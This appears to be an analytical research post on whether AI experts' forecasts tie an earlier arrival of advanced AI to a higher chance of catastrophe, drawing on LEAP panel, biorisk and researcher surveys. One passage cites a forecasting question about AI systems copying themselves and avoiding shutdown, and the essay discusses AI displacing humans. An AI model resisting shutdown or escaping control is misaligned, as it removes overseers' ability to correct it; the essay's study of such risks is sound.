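Both groups thought powerful AI about equally likely by 2100, so its arrival date can't explain this gap. They disagreed more about when AI would displace humans, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. That difference could explain more of the gap, though how much depends on the outcome. For the wider set of bad outcomes, which includes a halving of the population, the median probabilities before 2100 were 35% for the concerned group and 7.6% for the sceptics. Suppose both groups thought these outcomes equally likely once displacement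 had happened, and the concerned group gave displacement by 2100 an 80% chance. The sceptics would then have to give it about 17%, which is plausible for people with a median date of 2450. To explain the gap in existential catastrophe the same way, they would have to give displacement by 2100 only about a 0.5% chance, which is much harder to believe.

Displacement is also an awkward measure of arrival. Rosenberg and colleagues counted humans as displaced only once AI's power advantage over them was at least as large as humans' advantage over other species in 2023. Someone could give a late date because she expects AI to progress slowly, or because she expects people to keep control of very capable systems. In the second case, her date would already include a belief about how well things will go. One reader asked whether the question covers people who choose to follow the advice of AI systems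 that serve their interests.

The organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI by 2100, which makes the link between expected arrival dates and risk look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample. Advanced AI would have to arrive fairly early to pose a high risk by 2100, so choosing people with high risk estimates also tends to select people who expect it early. Leaving out everyone with middling estimates strengthens the contrast further. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how closely expected dates and risk estimates are related among AI experts as a whole.

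Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptical and concerned groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field. They also disagreed about three questions that aren't about timing: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

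The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. If they disagreed mainly about the pace of AI, questions about AI's abilities and economic effects should have been among the most useful, but most of them scored poorly. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Even so, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This measure weights each change of mind by how likely the participants think it is. A sceptic who would be alarmed by very fast progress but considers it unlikely would therefore add little to the score, so the pace of AI could matter more than these results suggest.

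## Do forecasters think an earlier arrival of advanced AI would make its outcome worse?

In a 2026 survey, AI experts judged a global catastrophe caused by AI to be about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030 as if it progressed slowly. This is the clearest sign so far that experts link timing and severity. But the rapid and slow scenarios differ in several ways besides when advanced AI arrives.

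### Slow and rapid progress

The forecasts come from the ninth round of the LEAP expert panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within any five-year period. The table shows the median expert's answers, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

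| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

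Panelists in the first round, in 2025, read longer descriptions of the scenarios. In the slow scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan and book a family holiday, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it.

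In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to require protective measures.

Most experts do expect smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Assuming such an event happens, the median expert put the chance of it coming by 2035 at 50% and by 2031 at 25%. A disaster in 2035 might serve as a warning in time to protect a world with slow progress, but in the rapid scenario AI would have surpassed people five years earlier.

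### What the fivefold difference mixes

Someone who assumes rapid progress is assuming that advanced AI arrives earlier, AI is more capable at any given date, and people have less time to prepare. Any of these could raise the risk of catastrophe by 2100, but only some would link an expert's beliefs about timing and severity.

Suppose first that only timing matters, so that conditional severity, c, is the same in both worlds. If F is the chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2100, then

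$$\frac{R_{\text{rapid}}}{R_{\text{slow}}} = \frac{c\,F_{\text{rapid}}}{c\,F_{\text{slow}}} = \frac{F_{\text{rapid}}}{F_{\text{slow}}}.$$

The ratio is five only if dangerous AI is a fifth as likely to arrive by 2100 in the slow world as in the rapid one. If it is certain to arrive in the rapid world, its chance in the slow world must be only 20%, even though developers there have seventy years after 2030 to build it.

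Other answers from the panel make this hard to believe if dangerous AI means AGI. In the eighth round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In the first round, the average expert had expected 28% of panelists to say in 2030 that progress had been slow, and 23% to say it had been rapid. Suppose these shares are the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If AGI is certain under rapid progress and has a 90% chance under moderate progress, its chance under slow progress must be about 46% for the overall chance to be 80%. Timing alone would then produce a ratio of about two.

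A ratio of five would require nearly all the doubt about AGI arriving this century to come from the slow world. This calculation combines an average with a median and uses shares from 2025. If experts now think slow progress is less likely than they did in 2025, a ratio of five is easier to reach.

The forecasts for the slow world match those for the rapid world twenty years earlier in 2050, but not in 2100. With a twenty-year delay, the slow world's risk by 2050 would equal the rapid world's risk by 2030, and the experts gave 1% for both. The slow world's risk by 2100 would equal the rapid world's risk by 2080, which is about 8% if risk grows steadily between 2050 and 2100, but the experts gave 2%. If delay alone explained the 2%, the slow world in 2100 would be only as far along as the rapid world in about 2035. The experts might believe this if they think slow progress now means slow progress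 for the rest of the century. They might also think that AI would be safer in the slow world when it arrived.

Greater capability probably explains much of the difference by 2030, when AI surpasses the best humans in one world and is a capable assistant in the other. Experts' written reasons suggest that time to adapt matters too, but nobody asked them how much of the increase it explains. A survey could find out by describing one level of ability and asking for the chance of catastrophe within twenty years of AI reaching it, first if that happens in 2030 and then if it happens in 2060. Capability and years of exposure would then be the same in both cases.

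The size of the effect also depends on the kind of harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert on the panel expected $46 billion in reported losses with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, or 52% more. A fivefold rise in the chance of catastrophe can accompany a fairly modest rise in typical harm. For instance, if harm followed a normal distribution, raising the average by about three-quarters of a standard deviation would increase the chance of crossing a threshold from 2% to 10%.

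The cybercrime forecasts also show that panelists treated the scenarios as evidence about the present. They expected losses of $31 billion in 2026 if progress to 2030 turned out to be rapid and $25 billion if it turned out to be slow. But 2026 was almost half over when they answered, and rapid progress in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026. Some of the difference in catastrophe risk may likewise reflect what panelists would infer about AI from rapid progress, and slowing AI down would not remove that part.

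The experts don't seem to expect rapid progress to do much to prevent other disasters, for example by helping people stop pandemics. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, a difference of five points. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, other causes again add about five points. However, experts disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

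### The dispute over the scenarios

In November 2025 a critic objected to the wording of the scenarios in the panel's first round. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened, with no option for anything less than slow progress. The critic thought that the slow scenario already described AGI or something close to it. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Even users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not predict such robots until mid-2032. Calling this future "slow" might lead panelists to see it as the least that could happen.

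One of the researchers behind the panel replied that a future with even less progress would still match the slow scenario best, so panelists could count it there. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The team had tested versions that described AI's current abilities, but longer surveys tire people and can make their answers worse. The researcher added that other questions in the survey cover a wider range of futures.

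The institute reworded its report in response to another of the critic's objections. Murphy and colleagues had originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had predicted the share of the panel's votes it would receive. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress should answer 30%, and so should one who is 99% sure. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may likewise be almost certain that the candidate will win. The researcher had defended treating the shares as probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgement will settle the question.

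The ninth round's catastrophe forecasts don't have this problem, because panelists assumed a scenario instead of predicting one. But a single estimate of the risk requires probabilities for the scenarios. If the shares from 2025 are good enough to use as those probabilities, and the risk with moderate progress lies between the risks in the other two scenarios, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%.

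The objection to the slow scenario matters more. Its 2% risk assumes that AI has kept improving after 2025, so the ratio might be larger if experts compared rapid progress with none. A panelist who thinks AI had nearly reached the slow scenario by mid-2026 also has to imagine what held it back for the next four years. If she imagines strict regulation, she may give a low risk because of the regulation rather than the later arrival of advanced AI. Such regulation is easy to imagine, since the median expert saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If she imagines a war that destroys chip factories, she might give a higher risk.

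### Epidemics and stated AI capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* separated capability from preparation better than LEAP did. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

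The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology experiments. This is another fivefold increase, but both figures are for a single year, so a longer period of exposure can't explain it. The experts also knew exactly which ability to assume.

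The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safety rules and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

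This supports part of the argument from preparation, because the experts thought the same capability would be about three times as dangerous without safeguards. But whether a later arrival would be safer depends on governments and companies using the extra years to introduce those safeguards, and the study did not compare the same capability arriving in 2026 and in 2036.

AI reached some of the capabilities in the study much sooner than the experts had predicted. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, in a test that the institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

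An expert who stood by her earlier answers would therefore have to raise her estimate for 2028 from about 0.3% to 1.5%. Her conditional forecast would stay the same, because she would only have learned that its condition was true. The early arrival also adds years of exposure. If the yearly risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it, an arrival in 2025 instead of 2030 raises the chance of at least one such epidemic during those five years from 1.5% to 7.3%, even though the capability is no more dangerous in any one year.

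However, an AI that matches virologists on a test might still not help an amateur make a virus. The experts may have raised their estimates partly because they assumed that an AI with this ability would have other dangerous abilities. If o3 passed the test without having those other abilities, the 1.5% estimate would be too high.

### One forecaster's estimates by date

In 2022, Lifland tried to estimate how the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI depends on when AGI arrives. For each of five periods, he gave the probability that AGI would arrive then and the probability of catastrophe if it did. He called the exercise exploratory and knew of no earlier survey that had asked this question.

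| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Chance that it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% |

His beliefs are linked in the strict sense, because the second column changes with the date, but the link is weak compared with his overall level of concern. If he moved all his probabilities one period earlier, his total would rise by only about five points. Between the midpoints of the periods, the risk falls by about two-thirds of a point a year at first and by a third of a point a year later. Both rates are lower than the one point a year that McAleese assumed.

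Lifland explained the small effect by dividing his 50% chance of success into three parts. He gave 10% to worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and he thought the date hardly matters there. He gave 20% to worlds where researchers succeed mainly through hard technical work, with help from weaker AI systems. Extra years would probably help in these worlds, though a later arrival might leave less time to work with powerful systems. He gave the last 20% to worlds where researchers succeed because developers and governments also coordinate to slow AI down. He guessed that a later date would help slightly there, since a longer wait probably brings more warning events, but he wasn't sure, because the leading developers might by then be less concerned about safety.

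These are one person's rough numbers, and he did not define AGI, but they have the advantage over the LEAP forecasts of assuming that AGI arrives. The risk in his earliest period is only 1.4 times the risk in his latest, compared with LEAP's ratio of five. A probability that starts near 50% cannot rise fivefold, but odds have no such limit, and the gap remains when we compare them. His odds of catastrophe are 2.3 times as high in the earliest period as in the latest, while the LEAP experts' odds by 2100 are 5.4 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

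### Would the surveys of AI researchers have detected the link?

The AI Impacts surveys provide a rough test of these estimates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%. In Lifland's estimates, moving AGI earlier by about that much raises the risk by about a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%. Raising 5% by a tenth gives 5.5%, while raising its odds by the same proportion as the odds in that example gives about 6%. Researchers who answer in round numbers would have written 5% in either case.

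A fivefold effect should be easier to see, but LEAP's scenarios don't include a date for AGI. Suppose that AGI arrives g years earlier in the rapid world than in the slow one, and that the risk rises by the same percentage for each year of earlier arrival. A shift of 13 years then multiplies the risk by

$$5^{13/g}.$$

The table shows what each assumption would do to an estimate of 5%.

| Assumed link | 5% estimate after dates move 13 years earlier |
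|---|---|
| Lifland's estimates | 5.5% |
| Fivefold effect, AGI 60 years apart | 7.1% |
| Fivefold effect, AGI 40 years apart | 8.4% |
| Fivefold effect, AGI 20 years apart | 14% |
| McAleese's one point a year | 18% |

With a gap of 40 years or less, many researchers would have moved from 5% to 10%. The average answer is a better test because it depends less on rounding. It was 15.7% in 2022, and the uncertainty in the 2023 result allows a rise to at most about 20%. A fivefold effect over 40 years would have raised it to about 26%, or a little less because people who already gave high probabilities had less room to raise them. Lifland's estimates would have raised it to 17.3%, which is within the uncertainty.

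By the December 2024 survey, the date had moved 18 years in total and the average had risen to 18.3%, close to the 17.9% implied by Lifland's slope. The match may be luck, given how much else changed between the surveys.

The surveys and LEAP may also agree more closely than the table suggests, because LEAP's ratio includes the greater chance that dangerous AI arrives before 2100, whereas the general extinction question has no deadline. If timing alone accounts for a factor of two, a factor of 2.5 remains for conditional severity. Spread over 40 years, that factor would raise a 5% estimate to 6.7% for a 13-year shift, a change that rounding could easily hide. It would raise the average to about 21%, just above the range consistent with the 2023 result.

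### Which pace would make researchers most optimistic?

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Size of change | Preferred slower | Preferred faster |
|---|---|---|
| Much | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| Somewhat | 29.9% | 22.8% |
| Total | 34.7% | 38.4% |

The other 26.9% preferred the current speed. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to consider whether careful developers would slow down while reckless ones caught up.

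These answers need not conflict with the LEAP panelists' agreement that faster progress raises the risk, because a researcher can believe that and still prefer faster progress. She might choose "somewhat faster" if she thinks it would raise the chance of an extremely bad outcome from 5% to 6% but also raise the chance of an extremely good one from 20% to 30%. A colleague who thinks the date makes no difference to the danger might choose "somewhat slower" to give workers more time to find new jobs.
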